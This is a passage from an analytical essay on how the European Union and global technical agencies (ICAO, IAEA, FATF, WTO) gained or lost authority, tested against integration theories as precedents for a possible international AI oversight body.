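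In later research, the link between trade and litigation has held up better than the claim that governments had little influence on the results. The economists Pitarakis and Tridimas found in 2003 that the legal system had increased trade between members, but did not think their result supported neofunctionalism. Stone Sweet replied that his theory had predicted it. In 2008 the political scientists Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found that the Court was more likely to side with a government when other governments had filed arguments in its support, as one would expect if judges feared being ignored or overruled. Stone Sweet and Brunell, whose 1998 conclusion this challenged, rejected the finding in a later article.

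### Four treaties and a currency

By the early 1980s European economies were growing slowly, and firms complained that they were losing ground to American and Japanese competitors with large home markets. The French government tried to revive its economy alone by spending more, but gave up in 1983 after repeated devaluations. When Jacques Delors became president of the Commission in 1985, he visited the national capitals to ask which large project they would support. A single market was the only one every government accepted. His colleague Lord Cockfield, a former minister in Margaret Thatcher's government, listed nearly 300 laws needed for it by the end of 1992.

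The ministers could not have passed all the single-market measures unanimously. At a summit in Milan in June 1985, the Italian chairman called a vote on whether to hold a conference to amend the treaty, and Britain, Denmark and Greece were outvoted. A majority could call the conference, but amendments needed every government's agreement, so the three could still have blocked them. All three eventually signed. Thatcher disliked giving up vetoes but accepted it to get the single market.

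| Treaty | Scope | Level | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single European Act (signed 1986, in force 1987) | Environment and research gained a treaty basis; foreign policy consultation came into a treaty | Majority votes on most single-market laws, but not on tax | All 12 members, after referendums in Denmark and Ireland |
| Maastricht (1992, 1993) | Money, citizenship, defence in principle, policing and asylum | An independent central bank; a parliamentary veto over some laws; fines for states that defy the Court | All 12, after referendums in Ireland, France and Denmark (two) |
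| Amsterdam (1997, 1999) | Employment policy, discrimination on grounds such as race and age | Asylum and immigration moved under Community rules, at first with vetoes | All 15, after referendums in Ireland and Denmark |
| Nice (2001, 2003) | Little change | Majority votes under about thirty more articles; new voting weights before ten countries joined in 2004 | All 15, after two referendums in Ireland |

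The euro raised the level of European authority much higher than anything before it. Since 1 January 1999 the European Central Bank has set a single interest rate, originally for eleven countries. Its governing council votes by simple majority and may not take instructions from governments. A finance minister in Rome or Madrid could no longer devalue the currency or press the national central bank for cheaper credit.

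Burley and Mattli quote the British scholar Stephen George's version of a functional explanation for monetary union. A common market needs stable exchange rates, stable rates require governments to give up control of them, and that leads to a monetary union, which needs a common economic policy. The members had agreed to let capital move freely from 1990, which made it much harder to keep exchange rates fixed while each country set its own interest rate. The French government also wanted a seat on the board of a common central bank, because Germany's central bank in effect already set interest rates for its neighbours.

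Britain does not fit the functional explanation well. It shared the single market and the free movement of capital, but it negotiated the right to stay out of the euro and did so until it left the Union. Denmark negotiated a similar right. Sweden had no such exemption, but its voters rejected the euro in 2003 and it has kept its own currency. Pressure from the market may have made a common currency attractive, but countries could stay in the market without adopting one.

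The next step in George's chain did not follow either. *Beyond the Community Method* describes the result as a paradox in which the Union became a state in monetary policy but remained an international organisation in economic policy. Governments kept control of taxes and spending but promised to hold budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines. The Commission took the ministers to the Court, which annulled their decision in July 2004 because they had not followed the proper steps. But the Court also held that it could not make ministers vote for sanctions, and neither country paid a fine.

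### How governments lose control

Governments made the final decision in each of these treaties, so any loss of control needs explaining. Pierson gave the best explanation in *The Path to European Integration* (1994), which he published in a journal in 1996. He accepted that governments are the most powerful actors at any given moment, but argued that they can lose control over the years as the effects of their decisions accumulate.

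Elected leaders worry mainly about the next election. Pierson quotes President Reagan's budget director, who refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A prime minister may therefore agree to give up a power if the loss will affect only a successor.

Even leaders who think ahead cannot foresee everything. By the 1990s the Community was making so many decisions, in such closely connected fields, that no government could follow them all. Ministers negotiated the main lines of a treaty, and the Commission, the Court and committees of experts supplied the details for years afterwards. A new government that wants something different also inherits the whole body of existing Community law.

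This matters mainly because governments often can't correct their mistakes, for two reasons that Pierson gives. First, the rules are hard to change. A treaty amendment needs unanimity, so one satisfied government can protect an article that the others regret. Repealing even an ordinary law takes a proposal from the Commission and a large majority. Second, firms build factories, workers move, and officials learn procedures on the assumption that the rules will last. These sunk costs make reversal harder each year. Pierson thought they had made leaving the Community "virtually unthinkable", which was too strong, since Britain later left.

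Working hours are a good example of the process. The Single European Act allowed majority votes on the health and safety of workers, and Thatcher's government accepted this while keeping its veto over employment rights. The Commission then proposed a maximum average working week of 48 hours as a health measure. The Council adopted it in 1993 with Britain abstaining. Britain asked the Court to annul it, but the Court upheld nearly all of it in 1996. By then, Britain could not remove the treaty article that allowed majority votes without the consent of governments that supported it. But Britain had secured a provision letting individual workers agree to longer hours, so it lost only part of its control over working hours.

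### The bargains

Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, thinks most of this account emphasizes the wrong causes. He studied five decisions between 1955 and 1992, from the Treaty of Rome to Maastricht. He argues that each government worked out what its main producers wanted and then bargained with the others, and that the governments with the least need for a deal got the best terms. In his account, they then gave powers to the Commission, the Court or a central bank because each wanted assurance that the others would keep their promises. He argues that economic interdependence was the main force behind these choices, ahead of security concerns, federalist ideals or the skill of people like Monnet and Delors.

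On this account, governments delegate power deliberately, accepting limits on themselves so that other governments are bound too. Moravcsik's *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* adds that neofunctionalist claims about the Union's history tend to fail once they are specific enough to check. It argues that governments' aims rarely came from unintended spillover and that the Commission was rarely decisive.

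Critics replied that Moravcsik had studied only the occasions on which governments were bound to look important. Helen Wallace, in Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues' *Review section symposium* (1999), found in his book a sharply defined picture of calculating statecraft by a few key governments, but not the whole story. In *The Choice for Europe*, his answer to the symposium, Moravcsik accepted that he had not told the entire story and defended testing specific hypotheses on limited kinds of evidence. He also accused his opponents of selection bias. Both criticisms have some merit, because whether a scholar finds that governments or judges mattered depends on whether they sample treaties or lawsuits.

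Pierson pointed out that, after the event, one can nearly always attribute aims to governments that make the outcome look intended. So the useful evidence is what governments said and did beforehand, and whether they tried to reverse results they disliked.

The record from 1963 on the Court's doctrines favours Pierson and Stone Sweet. Three of the six governments argued against direct effect and lost, so it is hard to describe the doctrine as part of the governments' bargain. The later record supports Moravcsik better. Governments renegotiated the treaties four times between 1985 and 2000 and never removed direct effect or precedence. At Maastricht they let the Court fine states that ignored its judgments, but kept it out of foreign policy and most of policing. By then they knew how the Court used its powers, and they chose where to extend them.

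Governments could also correct the Court. In May 1990 it ruled that company pensions counted as pay, so schemes could not set different pension ages for men and women. Governments and employers feared enormous bills for past years. The twelve governments attached a protocol to the Maastricht treaty that limited the ruling to work done after the date of the judgment, and the Court followed it. They could agree unanimously because they all faced the same cost. Attempts at reversal failed where some governments gained and others lost, as with working hours.

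The origins of the Single European Act are harder to settle. Stone Sweet thinks the Court's rulings on imports made it harder for governments to do nothing, until they had to act. Moravcsik thinks Cassis "at most, accelerated" the single market, and says that mutual recognition had been under discussion since the late 1960s. Stone Sweet rightly replies that governments had known of the idea for years without adopting it. But the single market also covered banking, insurance and capital, where the Court had decided little. Only about 2 per cent of the questions that national judges referred to it in 1980–84 concerned the right to set up a business in another country. Litigation explains the plan for goods better than the rest, and a recession and the failure of French policy would have pushed governments in the same direction.

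Moravcsik's account holds up well on when the treaties came and what governments refused to put in them, but much less well as a claim that nothing important happened by accident between treaties.

### Growth with and without consent

Between treaties, European authority grew without the approval of parliaments or voters. In 1991, for example, the Court ruled on Italy's failure to pass a law, required by a directive, to guarantee the wages of workers whose employer went bankrupt. Andrea Francovich and his colleagues were owed months of pay, and the Court held that a state could have to compensate people for such a failure, though no treaty article provided for this. Most of the growth in European authority was in its level, within fields the treaties already covered. Its scope could also grow without a new treaty, because a catch-all article let ministers legislate on matters the treaty did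 not list if they all agreed. They used it to pass environmental laws from the 1970s, before the Single European Act mentioned the environment.

Every major extension of Community powers was made by a treaty that every member ratified. Such treaties introduced majority voting on the single market, created the common currency and brought asylum policy under Community rules. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty in June 1992, it could not take effect until Denmark had negotiated exemptions from the euro and common defence and held a second vote. Irish voters held up the Nice treaty for more than a year. In Stone Sweet's own figures, lawsuits and the founding of lobby groups rose steeply after the Single European Act. Much of the later day-to-day growth in integration therefore followed from a decision that governments had openly taken.

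This consent was not entirely free. By 1992, a country that refused a treaty risked being left behind by partners who took most of its exports. Denmark and Ireland voted again after first voting no, while countries that had voted yes did not. By ratifying each treaty, countries also accepted, without a separate vote, everything the Court had added since the last one. Germany's constitutional court tried to limit this in October 1993. It allowed the country to ratify Maastricht, but reserved the right to decide whether European institutions had exceeded the powers Germany had given them.

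The European record partly supports the fear that an international body could gather power unnoticed. Legal authority grew step by step and proved hard to reverse. But it grew through national courts whose judgments governments already obeyed, and most international bodies have no such connection. When Texas ignored a judgment of the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, about Mexican prisoners on death row, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the judgment was not enforceable as domestic law without an act of Congress. An AI oversight body's rulings would also be unenforceable in American courts unless Congress, or a treaty written to take effect there directly, made them enforceable.

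## Referendums, crises and exits in the European Union, 2005 to 2026

For half a century European governments had built common authority by amending treaties, while judges settled questions the treaties left open. In December 2001 the governments called a convention to redesign the Union in public. About a hundred people, mostly members of national parliaments and the European Parliament, met in Brussels for sixteen months under Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, and chose to write a constitution. It would replace the existing treaties with one text, give the Union a foreign minister and turn the Court's doctrine of precedence into a written rule. The governments signed an amended version in October 2004.

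Federalists had long wanted a founding act like the EU's proposed Constitutional Treaty, which every country had to approve openly and any one country could therefore stop. In February 2005, 77 per cent of Spanish voters backed the treaty. On 29 May, 55 per cent of French voters rejected it, and three days later 62 per cent of Dutch voters did too. In polls for the Commission, French opponents mostly gave jobs and the economy as their reasons. Dutch opponents most often said they knew too little about the treaty, and about a fifth objected to losing national sovereignty.

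In 2007 the governments returned to amending the existing treaties. In the Treaty of Lisbon they left out the word "constitution", the flag, the anthem and the foreign minister's title. They kept most of the rest, including a standing president for their summits, a foreign policy chief, a binding charter of rights, and majority voting on about forty more subjects. Giscard d'Estaing remarked that they had only rearranged the tools in the box. The French and Dutch parliaments ratified the treaty without holding new referendums. Irish voters rejected it in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after the other governments gave Ireland guarantees on neutrality, tax and abortion law.

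The Lisbon Treaty is the closest the European record comes to what critics of accretion fear, because governments used a less visible method to get most of what voters had refused. But they did not do it secretly. Nicolas Sarkozy promised to send a shorter treaty through parliament during his winning 2007 campaign for the French presidency. The treaty also changed less than the quarrel over it suggests. Youngs (2026), in *Europe from Scratch*, calls it a minor increment on arrangements that governments had settled in the early 2000s, and finds the Union's structure largely unchanged since.

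### When voters start to pay attention

In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks built a theory around this kind of resistance. They argued that integration had become an issue in elections and referendums, so the preferences of voters and national parties now decided how far it went. Until then, a mostly uninterested public had left the subject to elites, a situation known as the "permissive consensus". Haas and Moravcsik had explained integration by efficiency and the division of gains. Hooghe and Marks added identity, which they thought was critical once the public became involved.

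In *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, Hooghe and Marks (2019) argue that interdependent countries have practical reasons to decide more things together. If ministers, officials and lobbyists handle the matter, they bargain over it as usual. But if a party or a newspaper turns it into an election issue, opponents can appeal to national identity. People who feel attached only to their own nation are the most likely to vote for nationalist parties, and governments that fear losing votes to those parties concede less in Brussels.

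Earlier theorists had not expected this. Schmitter wrote in 1969 that as joint decisions became more controversial, more people would take an interest, and their loyalties might eventually shift to the common centre. Hoffmann expected some leaders to turn nationalist but thought they were insulated from public opinion. Postfunctionalism allows for voters taking a country out of the Union.

Hooghe and Marks concede that postfunctionalism and its two main rivals are hard to falsify decisively. Postfunctionalism explains the votes of 2005 better than it explains why the Union gained so much authority over the next fifteen years. Hooghe and Marks see no compelling reason why the same causes would be limited to Europe. If they are right, an international AI agency could grow quietly only as long as no large party thought attacking it would win votes.

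### The unfinished currency

*Failing Forward?* (2016), by the political scientists Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier, tries to explain how the Union kept growing while its governments kept reaching inadequate agreements. In its account, governments that want different things settle for what the least willing will accept, which leaves gaps in the common arrangement that contribute to a crisis. Governments then find it easier to patch the arrangement than to abandon it, but again agree only on the minimum. Moravcsik's theory explains each bargain, and Haas's explains why one leads to the next.

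The euro is their main example. At Maastricht the governments gave the currency no common budget, and barred the Union and its members from taking on one another's debts. They also kept control of their own banks, which could offer politicians cheap loans for favoured industries, as Good Authority's *Is Europe failing or is it failing forward* points out. In October 2009 a new Greek government revealed a budget deficit of more than 12 per cent of national income, four times the limit. Lenders began to doubt that Greece could repay its debts, and then had the same doubts about Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy.

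In May 2010 the euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. The euro countries also set up a temporary rescue fund that could lend up to €440 billion to other euro countries. In 2012 they replaced it with a permanent one, the European Stability Mechanism, which can lend €500 billion. They founded it by a separate treaty, outside the Union's institutions. Germany's share of the votes is large enough to block any loan.

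The rescue fund still left each government to rescue its own banks, and because the banks held much of their government's debt, trouble in one spread to the other. In December 2011 the European Central Bank (ECB) lent banks large sums for three years. This seemed to steady the market for Spanish and Italian debt, but it tied banks and governments closer together and contributed to a worse crisis the following summer. In June 2012 the leaders agreed to put their banks under a joint supervisor, so that the rescue fund could put money directly into failing banks. Since November 2014 the ECB has supervised about 120 of the largest banks. But Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021), in *Failing forward?*, note that the fund never made a direct injection, and that governments ruled the option out when Cypriot banks got into trouble in 2013. The Commission proposed common insurance for bank deposits in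 2015, but governments did not adopt it over the next decade.

The ECB took the decisive step in the crisis. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank followed this with a programme to buy the debt of governments that accepted conditions. Interest rates fell, and the bank never had to buy any debt under the programme.

The euro crisis is the strongest support for Haas's theory since the early 1960s. Governments accepted common bank supervision that they had previously rejected, because sharing a currency without it had become dangerous. Yet ministers often declined to use the powers they created. They rewrote the deficit rules so that fines would take effect unless a weighted majority of ministers blocked them. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal had broken the rules, the Commission recommended setting their fines at zero.

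Delay also had economic costs. Copelovitch, Frieden and Walter report that the financial and euro crises together did Europe more lasting economic damage than the Great Depression. In 2016 Jones, Kelemen and Meunier warned that constant emergencies were eroding support for the Union. In 2021 they acknowledged that public support had recovered.

Their later article also narrows the theory by giving three conditions under which failing forward is likely. First, the crisis affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of something they share. Second, the Union already has some authority over the subject but not all of it. This matters because the Commission can do little where it has no role and has less to gain where its role is complete. Third, undoing the common arrangement would leave members worse off than extending it.

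### €750 billion for the pandemic

The coronavirus pandemic met all three conditions. It struck every member in early 2020, led governments to close borders inside the single market, and threatened heavily indebted countries such as Italy with another debt crisis. In May ministers let the Commission borrow up to €100 billion to lend to governments that were paying firms to keep workers on. In July the leaders agreed on NextGenerationEU, a fund worth €750 billion at 2018 prices, which the Commission would borrow on financial markets and the Union would repay by 2058.

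The Union had previously borrowed only to lend the money on. This time it would provide €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans. The Commission had proposed €500 billion in grants, but the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden led the opposition that reduced the sum. Italy alone qualified for more than €190 billion in grants and loans.

The fund only partly fits the failing-forward pattern, because the crisis began with a virus rather than a flaw in the Union's own institutions. Still, the lack of a common budget made the recession more dangerous, and earlier schemes had given the Commission some experience of borrowing. In the 2021 collection, Martin Rhodes thought that the leaders had gone well beyond the minimum and that the Union's early response was at least as good as the American one. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia thought the fund was too small to steady the whole economy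 and did not address the imbalances between euro countries. The fund was also officially temporary.

Later events support Howarth and Quaglia on whether the fund would last. The governments did not renew it, and they still have to agree on how to repay its debt. Germany's constitutional court accepted the fund in December 2022 partly because the governments had limited its size, duration and purpose, so a permanent version would face a harder legal test.

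### Refugees and Brexit

The refugee crisis of 2015 shows what happens when governments can easily retreat from integration. About 1.3 million people applied for asylum in the Union that year. Under Union rules, the country where asylum seekers first arrived was usually responsible for them, which put most of the burden on Greece and Italy. In September ministers voted to spread 120,000 people across the Union, in addition to the 40,000 they had already agreed to move. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the plan.

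Hungary and Poland nevertheless took nobody under the scheme, and governments moved fewer than 35,000 people in all. The Court upheld the decision in 2017. In 2020 it ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken the law, but by then the scheme had expired. Hooghe and Marks note that even suspending passport-free travel completely would not have badly hurt economic growth, so countries far from the Mediterranean could refuse to cooperate with little harm to themselves.

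The Union still gained some authority. Its border agency, Frontex, grew from about 300 staff in 2015 to more than 2,100 in 2023. In 2024 governments agreed on new asylum rules that avoid the kind of compulsion that had failed in 2015. Under these rules, a country that does not want to take people in can pay or provide other help instead.

British voters chose to leave the Union on 23 June 2016, by 52 per cent to 48. The prime minister, David Cameron, had promised the referendum to contain the UK Independence Party and the opponents of membership in his own Conservative Party. Hooghe and Marks describe a campaign in which the two sides talked past each other, with Remainers warning of economic losses and Leavers stressing self-government. Immigration was the decisive issue. The vote is the best case for postfunctionalism, because voters chose to leave even though the Union took 43 per cent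 of Britain's exports and supplied 53 per cent of its imports.

In early 2019 Hooghe and Marks thought both theories gave Britain reason to stay closely tied to the Union. A Moravcsik-style view suggested to them that Britain would make a symbolic break but keep part of the single market, while a neofunctionalist view suggested that it would remain extensively subject to EU rules and the Court for the foreseeable future. Britain left the Union in January 2020, and the single market and customs union at the end of that year. Only Northern Ireland stayed under EU rules for goods, to avoid a hard border with Ireland.

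Britain left the Union three and a half years after its referendum, using a procedure that the convention of 2002–03 had drafted and the governments had kept in the Treaty of Lisbon. For Britain, leaving was spill-back in nearly every field, although the Union's authority over its remaining members did not shrink. Britain's official forecaster expects leaving to lower the country's productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. No other country has followed, and the French and Italian nationalist parties that had campaigned to give up the euro dropped the idea.

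Lisa Conant, another contributor to the 2021 collection, connects Brexit to the failing-forward pattern. Governments had defined the rights of EU citizens in other member states incompletely. People sued, and the Court expanded those rights, which led to a backlash that helped the Leave campaign. The gaps in the definition also let the British government deny a vote in the referendum to millions of people the result would affect, including most citizens of other EU countries living in Britain.

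### Defence, debt and the argument of 2025

Monnet wrote in his memoirs that Europe would be forged in crises. Buti and Messori (2025), in *Jean Monnet was wrong*, argue that this no longer holds. They had thought that European countries act together after an outside shock that hits them all, as the pandemic did, and quarrel when people can blame one country, as they blamed Greece. By that reasoning, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Donald Trump's hostility to Europe should have brought members together, but most of the extra military spending stayed national and plans to improve competitiveness had no common funding. Buti and Messori attribute this to the growing number of governments that include nationalist parties, and recommend lower-profile work on the single market until the politics improves.

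Their account of defence is broadly right. Member states spent about €343 billion on their armed forces in 2024, and the treaties forbid the Union to pay for military operations from its budget. Finland and Sweden responded to the invasion by joining NATO. The Union does more in defence than it did in 2004, but mostly by providing finance. In May 2025 ministers created a fund of €150 billion in loans for buying weapons, preferably together. They used an emergency article that requires only a weighted majority and gives the European Parliament no vote. The Parliament challenged the use of that article in the Court.

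Buti and Messori are less convincing on borrowing, because four months after they wrote, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine. According to The Irish Times' *Leaders demand all hands on deck to fund Ukraine aid package* (2026), Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic refused to take part, and the other 24 member states went ahead. The table lists the main joint funds and loans since the euro crisis.

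| Year of agreement | Purpose | Maximum size | Participants | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rescue of euro countries | €500 billion in loans | Euro countries, by separate treaty | Permanent |
| 2020 | Wage support in the pandemic | €100 billion in loans | All 27 | Lending ended in 2022 |
| 2020 | Recovery from the pandemic | €750 billion in grants and loans | All 27 | Repayment until 2058 |
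| 2025 | Weapons purchases | €150 billion in loans | Members that apply | Lending until 2030 |
| 2025 | Ukraine | €90 billion | 24 of 27 | Covers two years |

Governments have therefore kept returning to common debt, but have created only one permanent fund, outside the Union's institutions. In November 2026 they were considering another €45 billion for Ukraine, €25 billion of it for the armed forces. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, called further opt-outs unacceptable, while Bulgaria's prime minister said his country would not join a common loan. Members also disagree widely on how much to borrow. Spain has proposed €850 billion a year in common borrowing, according to Euronews' *Spain pitches €850bn per year in common EU borrowing* (2026), while the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in November that Europe must not take on more debt.

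The leaders also failed to settle the Union's budget for 2028 to 2034. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* reports that António Costa, who chairs their summits, had proposed €1.78 trillion, down from nearly €2 trillion in the Commission's plan. On 27 November, after more than twelve hours of talks, they put off the decision until a summit on 17 and 18 December. AP's *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* adds that the Union also needs money to repay its pandemic debt, which AP now puts at €850 billion.

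Webber (2019) criticises both theories that expect integration to advance and theories that expect it to unravel. Events since 2020 support both criticisms, because the Union has lost a large member and taken on more debt than ever before. Jones (2025), in *Europe*, thinks the Union could still collapse if members and outsiders demand more from it than it can supply. The emphasis is more pessimistic than in his work on failing forward, although he also thinks that reform and enlargement could prevent a collapse.

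### Seventy-five years after the Treaty of Paris

The European Union comes closer to passing the breadth test for a de facto world government than any of the other three tests. Its laws cover trade, farming, competition, the environment, data protection, banking, migration and, since 2024, advanced AI models, which an AI Office in the Commission supervises. National governments still decide most questions of income tax, pensions, schools, hospitals, policing and defence. The Union binds only 27 of the UN's 193 members, so it can pass the test of reach only within Europe.

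The European Union enforces its law unevenly. It has no army or prisons, and its police agency cannot arrest anyone. National judges and officials apply its law, and they usually do so even when their government dislikes the result. In 2018, after the European Court ordered Poland to suspend a law that had forced judges out, the government reinstated them. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a judgment on asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. This method works best on countries that receive more from the budget than they pay in, unlike Germany and the Netherlands. Suspending a member's voting rights for serious breaches of democratic principles requires a unanimous finding by the other members, and for years Hungary and Poland were ready to block such a finding against each other.

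The Union is weakest in money and staff. Its annual budget is about €190 billion, of which farming and aid to poorer regions each take about a third. The Korea Times' *EU leaders divided over budget spending as they weigh $49 bil. loan* (2026) puts the next budget at between 1 and 1.2 per cent of members' national income, whereas national governments together spend almost half of that income. The Union's institutions and agencies employ about 60,000 people, not many more than the city of Paris.

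The Union cannot tax people or companies on its own authority. It receives most of the customs duties that members collect, a levy based on their unrecycled plastic waste, and contributions based mainly on the size of their economies. Any new source of revenue requires unanimity and approval in each country under its own constitutional rules. The Union is weaker in this respect than the High Authority of 1952, which could tax coal and steel producers directly. Officials had to rethink their plans for Europe-wide taxes in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Back to the drawing board for Europe-wide taxes* (2026). In November Costa proposed a tax on digital services worth about €5 billion a year. Ireland, where several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters, opposed it.

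The Union cannot decide for itself what powers it has. Germany's constitutional court made this a condition of German membership in its June 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, holding that the German constitution does not let parliament give the Union the power to enlarge its own powers. Lisbon contains clauses that allow leaders to replace unanimity with majority voting in some fields without a new treaty, and the court ruled that Germany's government may not agree to such a change until parliament has approved it. The court also held that joining a European federal state would require a new decision by the German people.

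In May 2020 the same court went further and ruled that the ECB and the European Court had both exceeded their powers over a programme of government bond purchases. It gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed the economic side effects. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. The Commission began legal action against Germany and dropped it in December 2021, after the German government promised to respect the precedence of EU law. Neither court has withdrawn its claim to final authority.

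Whether members can leave depends on how deeply they have joined. Britain, which had its own currency, left. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms lenders had set for a new rescue. Greek banks were closed, and leaving the euro might have wiped out much of the value of people's savings. About a week later the Greek government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Greece kept the legal right to leave the Union, but Jones and colleagues observe that it preferred years of austerity to giving up the euro, and that even sceptical creditors thought pushing it out was too risky. Euro members therefore come close to meeting the last test.

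After seventy-five years of gradual integration, the European Union has strong legal and monetary powers but a very small budget and almost no means of physical force. Even this required the favourable conditions that Schmitter listed and courts that governments obey. Governments gave the Union real power over money and markets, where Hoffmann expected integration to go furthest, but kept control of taxation and armies.

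## How global technical agencies gained and lost powers, 1944 to 2026

Worldwide agencies lack most of the advantages that helped the European Union grow. Haas found little growth at the ILO, but the ILO is unusual because it includes union and employer delegates. Aviation, nuclear material, illicit finance, trade and disease are better tests, because governments need common rules in all five fields and notice quickly when those rules fail.

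### Common rules for aircraft but not for airlines

In November 1944 more than fifty governments sent delegates to Chicago to decide how airlines would fly between countries after the war. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, because it feared the large American transport fleet would take over the market. The United States wanted open competition. Neither country gave way, so the delegates left routes and fares to deals between pairs of governments. They agreed far more easily on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The Chicago Convention therefore gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which started work in 1947, wide technical powers and almost no economic ones.

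The elected Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless most member states object. A government that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. ICAO cannot fine that government, but other countries may refuse its aircraft and pilots. Most governments try to comply because their airlines need to land abroad.

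Members later added standards on noise (1971), hijacking (1974) and engine emissions (1981). ICAO's authority also grew after the United States and the European Union each began to act alone. In 1992 the United States started checking whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly, and restricted airlines from countries that failed. Many governments preferred international inspectors to American ones, and ICAO made its safety audits compulsory from 1999. In 2012 the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on a worldwide scheme that makes airlines pay to offset growth in emissions. The scheme began as voluntary and becomes compulsory for most large aviation countries in 2027.

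After eighty years of technical success, ICAO still has no authority over routes and fares. Governments found that bilateral deals worked well enough, much as the six had found that they could manage with a narrow agreement on coke and no common transport policy.

### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread civil nuclear technology and to check that nobody used the agency's help to make weapons. At first it inspected only what governments submitted to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under inspection. In practice, inspectors checked the material governments declared, in the places they declared.

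After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. Counting declared material was of limited use without also looking for undeclared material. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to fill this gap, an expansion of inspection powers much like the functional spillover Haas had described. A country that accepts the Protocol must declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit other locations, usually at a day's notice. But each government decides whether to accept it. More than 140 have done so, while Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have not.

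North Korea had meanwhile shown that a determined government could reject inspections and build a nuclear bomb. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left the IAEA in 1994, expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002 and announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote of its Board and its General Conference, but this does not deter a government that wants to leave.

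Iran accepted the Additional Protocol, along with tighter monitoring, in a 2015 agreement with six powers. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran's stock at the time included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. A deal to resume inspections, reached in Cairo in September, collapsed after UN sanctions returned. In February 2026 the IAEA still could not verify how much of that uranium remained or where it was. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

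Hoffmann's expectation about security fits this history well. Members let the inspectors' authority grow when a failure frightened them, but the governments that most needed inspecting were the most willing to shut inspectors out.

### Dirty money and the blacklist

In July 1989 G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. It had 16 members, no founding treaty and a small secretariat in the OECD's Paris offices. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, cites the FATF as an example of governments moving quickly because they began with what a new body had to do, a method Mitrany would have approved of. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies, suggests that formal treaty commitments were easier to get when ICAO was founded, and that overlapping formal and informal bodies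 now share much of the work.

In 1990 the FATF issued forty recommendations, including some on how banks should check their customers. Members extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, and to terrorist funding in October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September. In 2012 they added the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in 2019 they set detailed rules for cryptocurrency businesses. Ministers, who had previously renewed the FATF for fixed terms, made it permanent the same year.

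The FATF's recommendations are not legally binding. Officials from other members visit each country, compare its laws and their results with the recommendations, and publish a report. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on what bankers call the grey list. It puts the worst cases on the blacklist and asks members to take special measures against them. Banks then charge customers from listed countries more, check them more closely or drop them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of national income.

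The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which began as a task force on drug money, has shaped banking law almost everywhere without a treaty that parliaments could have refused. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, almost none of them members. By the end of 2006 it had removed them all from the list after they changed their laws or practices. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations.

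The FATF is the best precedent for a global body gaining powers gradually, but finance ministries drove each step, usually led by the United States, and the members decide by consensus. Its pressure works much better on small countries than on large ones. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for failing to find out who really owned American companies, but the FATF did not grey-list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. North Korea and Iran, which were already largely cut off from Western banks, have changed little despite years on the blacklist.

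### The trade court that ran out of judges

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in force from 1948, let governments complain about each other's trade barriers, but the losing side could block the ruling. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they agreed that a ruling would stand unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. They also created an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom would hear each appeal. Governments granted this large increase in authority openly by treaty, and the United States had wanted it.

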